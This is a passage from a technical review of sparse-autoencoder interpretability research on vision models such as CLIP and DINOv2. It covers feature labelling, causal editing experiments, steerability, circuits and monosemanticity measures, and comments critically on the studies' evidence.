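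Researchers also have to choose which tokens to train on. Stevens and colleagues used patches, which show where in an image a feature is active. For image encoders, Olson and colleagues used the class token, which suits questions about what the image as a whole contains.

Features are harder to label in vision models than in language models. A person has to look at the images and patches where a feature fires and guess what they have in common. A model that handles both images and text can automate this by comparing the pictures. Another automatic method finds the words whose vectors best match the feature. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* argues that methods based on a word list can't find anything missing from the list, and describes automatic labelling as considerably more challenging for vision than for language.

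Causal tests on an image encoder need an extra component to turn its output vector into a prediction. CLIP's developers trained an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. Researchers can therefore classify a picture by comparing its vector with those of phrases such as "A photo of a tabby cat". DINOv2, another widely used encoder, learned from images without captions, so researchers have to train a classifier on top of it. An intervention then tests the encoder and the classifier together.

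### The first attempts

Joseph and colleagues list several projects from 2024. Hugo Fry and Gytis Daujotas each used SAEs to extract interpretable features from CLIP's image encoder, and Daujotas also used features to modify an image generator's output. Liv Gorton found curve detectors in InceptionV1, an older convolutional network, that earlier studies of its neurons had missed. Hyesu Lim and colleagues built an SAE that shows which parts of an image activate a feature.

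Sukrut Rao and colleagues used SAE features for a more practical purpose, to build concept bottleneck models. Such a model first scores an image on a list of named concepts and then predicts its class from those scores alone, so a person can see which concepts led to the prediction. Traditionally, someone had to write the list and label images for every concept. Rao and colleagues obtained the concepts from an SAE trained on CLIP and named them automatically with CLIP's text encoder. The list didn't depend on any one classification task.

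Most of this early work covered only the later layers of a model and relied on few examples, according to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. These studies showed that SAEs can find describable features in images, but gave little evidence of how common such features are.

### Testing a label by editing patches

Stevens and colleagues treat a feature's label as a hypothesis that an experiment can refute. They trained SAEs with 24,576 features on patch activations from layer 11 of CLIP and DINOv2, using 100 million activations for CLIP. In their software, a user highlights part of an image and sees other images that activate the features most active there. If highlighting a blue jay's wing brings up pictures of blue feathers, the hypothesis is that the feature represents blue feathers and that the model uses it to recognise the bird.

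To test this, they lower the feature's strength with the same kind of edit that researchers use on language models. The edited activations then pass through the rest of CLIP to a classifier for 200 bird species, which has an accuracy of 79.9%. Four of the published examples are:

| Bird in the image | Feature suppressed | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
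| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

In each case, the newly predicted species resembles the original but lacks the suppressed marking, so the two work much like a minimal pair. With 199 other species available, random damage to the activations would seldom produce such a close match.

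They ran a second test on DINOv2 with a classifier that gives every patch a label, such as sand, water or wall. After they suppressed a sand feature throughout an image of a beach, the classifier labelled the sandy patches as earth or water, while the other patches hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than the bird examples because we can also see what the edit leaves unchanged in the rest of the image. Suppressing another feature, which they describe as car-like, removed a van as well as the cars, so "car" is probably too narrow a label for it.

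Stevens and colleagues found their examples by exploring images by hand. They do not report how often an edit gave the expected result or what happened when they suppressed random features. Their examples show that SAEs can identify and manipulate features, but without a success rate, they do not support the abstract's claim that SAEs do this "reliably".

One CLIP feature fires on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 feature also fires on Brazilian images, but it fires most strongly on lamps in the training set. Another CLIP feature fires on crashed cars, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. The closest DINOv2 feature misses some of these examples.

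Stevens and colleagues conclude that learning from captions gave CLIP more abstract features. This is plausible, since pictures that look nothing alike can have similar captions. But CLIP and DINOv2 also differ in their training images and methods, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of captions. One SAE per model is also weak evidence that DINOv2 lacks a feature, given how much SAE dictionaries for language models changed with the random seed. It would be better to compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained with captions, and to train several SAEs on each.

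### How many features can steer CLIP

Joseph and colleagues measured the effects of thousands of features. They gave CLIP a vocabulary of 5,000 words and converted its similarity to each word into a probability. Then they set one feature to a fixed strength at every patch and calculated its steerability:

S = average over images of Σᵥ (P̃ᵥ − Pᵥ)²

Pᵥ is the original probability of word v, and P̃ᵥ is its probability after steering. Suppose the original probabilities are all very small. If steering moves all the probability to one word, S is about 1. If it spreads the probability equally over four words, S is about 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Joseph and colleagues call a feature steerable if S is above 0.10, which corresponds to an even spread over fewer than ten words.

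Of 12,000 features sampled from layer 11, 1,322 (11%) were steerable. About 100 of these could move essentially all the probability to one word, such as "dragon". Joseph and colleagues used a steering strength of 150 because larger values changed nothing further. They suggest that the other features may have little influence on CLIP's output, may work only together with related features, or may represent something that no word in the vocabulary describes.

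A feature with a high score has a concentrated effect, but not necessarily a single meaning. The researchers point out that a feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would still score well. A coherent feature can also score badly, as one of theirs does because it promotes "sand", "desert", "beach", "ground" and "floor" without favoring any one of them. The score also leaves out the images that activate a feature, so it doesn't test whether a feature that promotes the word "dragon" also fires on images of dragons.

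Steering with features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for neurons. Much of this advantage comes from the size of the dictionary. Joseph and colleagues sampled a quarter of the features, about 12,000, and a quarter of the neurons, which is only 192 if the neurons are the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. In that case, they sampled 64 times as many features as neurons but reached only 11 times as many words. The share of steerable units was also similar for features and neurons. Steering with 12,000 random directions would show how much the SAE adds beyond a larger number of directions.

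### Denser codes for images

The same study found that more SAE features are active at once in CLIP than in the language model GPT-2. In CLIP, 300 to 700 features were active on each image patch, with more in the centre of the image than at the edges. Public SAEs for GPT-2 had 20 to 50 active features per token. Joseph and colleagues describe this as 3 to 14 times as many, but their own ranges give 6 to 35 times. CLIP's class token was more like text in the early layers, where few features were active on it, but many more became active around layers 6 and 7.

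They suggest that vision and language models process information in fundamentally different ways. However, the number of active features also depends on the SAE's settings. For the MLP output of CLIP's first layer, reducing the weight of the L1 penalty by a factor of ten raised the average number of active features from 57 to 598, but the share of variance explained only from 89% to 99%. TopK SAEs with 64 active features explained 68% to 83% of the variance in the residual stream. A fair comparison between CLIP and GPT-2 would use SAEs that reconstruct both models' activations equally well.

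If the difference holds up, images fit the sparsity assumption behind SAEs less well than text does. Hundreds of active features also make the code for an image patch harder for a person to interpret.

### Removing what misleads the model

Joseph and colleagues also used features to correct errors. Their method requires images with and without an unwanted property. They select the features that are more active on average when the property is present and set them to zero. Nguyen and colleagues selected candidate negation features in a similar way.

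In one test, CLIP had to classify photographs of celebrities by gender, and blond hair misled it. On the combination of gender and hair colour where CLIP did worst, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1% when the researchers ablated features for blondness in layer 7 or 8. Ablating random features in those layers did not help, nor did ablating neurons selected in the same way. In a similar test, CLIP had to tell waterbirds from landbirds when the background suggested the wrong answer. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%, and ablating features in most layers brought no improvement. It reached 36.6% when the researchers allowed accuracy in other groups to fall by up to four points.

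Another test concerned writing inside a picture. CLIP may classify a photograph of something else as a tiger if someone writes "tiger" across it. Joseph and colleagues added misleading words to ordinary photographs to make pairs that differed only in the writing. They selected 495 of the 49,152 features in the last layer, about 1%. Ablating these features raised accuracy on three benchmarks from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, but lowered it by 0.7 points on normal images.

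The abstract claims better results than any earlier defence, but the SAE alone beat the best existing method on only one benchmark, by one point. That method, which adds a learned token to the text prompt, scored 73%, 66% and 83%. Combining the two methods gave 73%, 67% and 88%.

### From colours to objects

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* gives the broadest account of what vision features represent. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on every layer of three models: CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained to classify labelled images. They annotated 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total.

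Before that, they rated a mixture of features and neurons without knowing which was which, giving 1 for interpretable, 0.5 for maybe and 0 for not. They rated 640 examples per layer, and 16 people outside the field rated examples in a similar way. Both groups found features clearly more interpretable than neurons in every layer. Bricken and colleagues had found the same for a small language model, but with a single rater from their own team, so the outside raters make this a better test.

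Features in early layers mostly respond to colours, lines and other patterns within a patch. Those in later layers respond to parts of objects, such as the foreheads of various animals, and then to whole objects. Yun and colleagues had described a comparable progression in BERT, from word senses to patterns in longer stretches of text. As with single-token features in language models, the early features may reveal little about what the network learned. Comparing them with features from a network with random weights would help to settle this.

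Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than those at either end. Some responded to the space between two objects or to vanishing points, the places where parallel lines appear to meet. In Pythia-70M, by contrast, interpretability declined steadily with depth, but those features were scored automatically, while these were rated by people looking at pictures.

In the transformer trained on labelled images, each curve detector fires most strongly for curves at one angle, and together the detectors cover all angles. Each position detector in the early layers fires on a particular row, column or patch, and together they cover the whole image. Researchers had already found similar units of both kinds in other networks, which is some evidence that these features are not artifacts of one SAE.

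### Circuits without positions

The researchers also connected features into circuits, using a gradient-based estimate like the one Marks and colleagues used for subject-verb agreement. Tracking every feature at each of a vision transformer's hundreds of patches would produce an enormous graph, so the researchers averaged each feature over all patches and followed only the residual stream from layer to layer.

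For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit starts with features for the colour green in layers 0 to 5. Detectors for round shapes appear in layer 6, and detectors for round fruit appear in layer 8. In layer 9, a feature specific to Granny Smiths combines colour and shape.

They measured faithfulness on 1,500 images, using the same formula as for the agreement circuits. The table gives the score as a percentage, combined over circuits of different sizes.

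| Units in the circuit | Labelled-image model | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Selected neurons | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Selected features | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

Feature circuits did much better than neuron circuits, as they had for agreement. The same reservations apply, since the neurons appear to be coordinates of the residual stream and a circuit can include reconstruction errors.

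The researchers also removed each circuit to test whether the model's performance depended on it. In the model trained on labelled images, removing the circuit eliminated 99.6% of the performance, but removing random features eliminated 78.1%. This second measure is therefore weaker evidence that the method picked the right features.

In one circuit, the feature for freight cars draws on features for containers, wheels and graffiti. The link to graffiti is misleading, and it arises because freight cars in the training images often have graffiti on them. The researchers ablated one misleading feature for each of seven classes, after inspecting a single image per class. The model became better at telling images of the class from images that contained only the misleading property, with the average score rising from 0.854 to 0.904 (1 is perfect). Its overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.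 A method that analyses all the training images for each class reached 0.917. Marks and colleagues had used feature labels in the same way to stop a classifier from relying on gender, so this use of SAEs carried over well to vision models.

### Scoring a feature by its images

Human ratings are slow, so other researchers looked for numerical measures of whether a vision feature has a single meaning. In 2025, Pach and colleagues introduced a framework for measuring this in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They report that units in SAEs trained on models such as CLIP are significantly more monosemantic than the models' neurons.

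One simple way to build such a score is to have a separate vision model rate how similar a feature's images are to one another, giving more weight to pairs that activate the feature strongly. In an invented example, a feature activates with strength 1 on images A and B and 0.5 on image C. Each pair's weight is the product of its two strengths, so A and B get 1 and the two pairs with C get 0.5 each. If the similarities are 0.9 for A and B, 0.3 for A and C, and 0.2 for B and C, the weighted average is (0.9 + 0.15 + 0.1)/2, or about 0.58.

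The result depends heavily on the model used to measure similarity. A photograph of a car crash and a cartoon of a plane crash look very different, so one that compares images by appearance would give the CLIP crash feature a low score even though the feature has one clear meaning.

Olson and colleagues avoided this problem by using WordNet, a database that arranges words into categories. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, come from WordNet, so each class belongs to a series of broader categories, as a breed of corgi belongs to corgis and then to dogs. For each feature, Olson and colleagues took the classes on which it fires, found the smallest category that contains them all, and calculated:

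coverage = number of classes the feature fires on / number of classes in that category

A feature that fires on all ten classes of a category has a coverage of 1. If it also fires on one unrelated class, the smallest category that contains all eleven might have 800 classes, and coverage would fall to 11/800, or about 0.01. The researchers acknowledge that the measure can score a feature too low because of a single exception.

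Across all 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 features had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the model's own 61,440 coordinates. A feature that fires on only one class automatically scores 1, so the most useful result is that 90 features in layer 36 each matched a category with several classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. The comparison with random directions shows that the SAEs found real structure, but only about one feature in a thousand passed. Feature absorption could explain some of the failures, since a general dog feature that doesn't fire on a few breeds would have incomplete coverage.

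SAEs can also be designed with such categories in mind. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* proposes one that learns features in a hierarchy.

### Classifying photographs and artworks

Olson and colleagues also tested whether SAE codes help with classification. They trained two classifiers on ImageNet photographs, one using a model's original class-token activation and the other using its SAE code, and then tested both on other kinds of images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

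| Test images | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with SAE | CLIP | CLIP with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 83.2 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| New photographs | 75.0 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| Sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| Difficult photographs | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other art | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 |

The SAE helped in seven of the ten comparisons, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had found no such benefit for a language model. The SAE's extra width probably doesn't explain the benefit, because SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty did about as well as the original activations. But the researchers tuned the classifiers only lightly, and they suspect training the SAE on ImageNet first made the ImageNet classes easier to predict.

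The losses on artworks are consistent with this. An SAE trained on photographs is unlikely to learn features that matter only for paintings and cartoons, so its code may discard information the classifier needs for those images. With ResNet, an older model trained only on ImageNet, the SAE lowered accuracy on all five sets of images.

### Pictures and words in one dictionary

Several language studies had found features that work across languages. CLIP features mostly did not work across images and text in the same way, even though CLIP places images and captions in the same space. A feature that did would fire both on pictures of dogs and on the word "dog". *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) calls the problem a split dictionary, meaning that many features fire only on images or only on text. *Sparse CLIP* says that this is true of most learned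 features.

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable reading in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*. They also found that most concepts were specific to images or to text, but report that "cross-modal bridges" link these concepts. A picture of a dog and the word "dog" could then activate different but linked features, much as an SAE can represent one property through several features. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* instead trains the SAE to give similar codes to an image and a text with the same meaning. *Sparse CLIP* builds sparsity into the training of CLIP.

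Olson and colleagues found signs that text and images share features in LLaVA, a language model that takes images as input. For example, they asked it in words what a clock is, then showed it a clock and asked for a description that did not name the object. The most active features overlapped for nearly all the classes they examined. However, they recorded the features for the image while LLaVA was writing its description, so both sets may reflect text about the object. They call this result preliminary and give no measure of the overlap.

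There is better evidence that image features can affect the text a model generates. Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA's output by changing features in its CLIP image encoder.

### Is there anything like negation or syntax?

None of these studies tested negation in images. A photograph has no equivalent of "not", and a model can often represent absence without a dedicated feature. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed the feature for the Canada warbler's black necklace, the classifier predicted a similar bird that has none. A weak necklace feature was apparently enough to represent "no necklace". This resembles the finding that Pythia-70M marks plural nouns and treats the singular as the default, but it differs from negation, which sentences mark explicitly. Some pictures contain an explicit marker, such as the red bar on a no-smoking sign, but the studies did not compare such signs with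 and without the bar.

Syntax has a closer parallel in vision, since the meaning of a picture also depends on how its parts are arranged. Some vision features respond to arrangement. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes one that fires on the left side of an object and traces it to simpler position detectors. It also shows how features for lines combine into features for curves. These results concern location and shape, and do not show that a model represents a relation between two objects.

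A test for relations would need pairs of images with the same objects in different roles, such as a cup on a book and a book on a cup. Features for "cup" and "book" would be equally active on both images, just as features for "actor" and "chef" would be in Zhang and McCoy's sentences. The circuits described above would have trouble telling such images apart, because averaging over patches discards where each feature is active.

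Image generators offer another way to study real negation and syntax, because they take written prompts. Olson and colleagues trained an SAE on the text encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion and steered its features to change the pictures. They used a model that accepts images to label the differences between pictures made with and without steering. The labels included "desert", "cartoon character" and "elderly". To check them, they used CLIP to measure the similarity between the steered pictures and the original prompt. The average was 0.216, and it rose to 0.228 when they added the label to the prompt. This supports the labels, but the increase is small, and they do not report the effect of adding an unrelated word.

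Before steering, Olson and colleagues kept only features that fire on nouns, adjectives and adverbs, about 10% of the total. They wanted to find visible attributes, so this filter suited their aim, but it removed most features for function words such as "of" and "the". All the labels they list are for visible things or general styles, and none concerns negation or grammar. Researchers could use the same SAE to compare "a street with cars" and "a street without cars". If ablating a feature at "without" made cars appear in the picture, that feature would have a causal role in negation.
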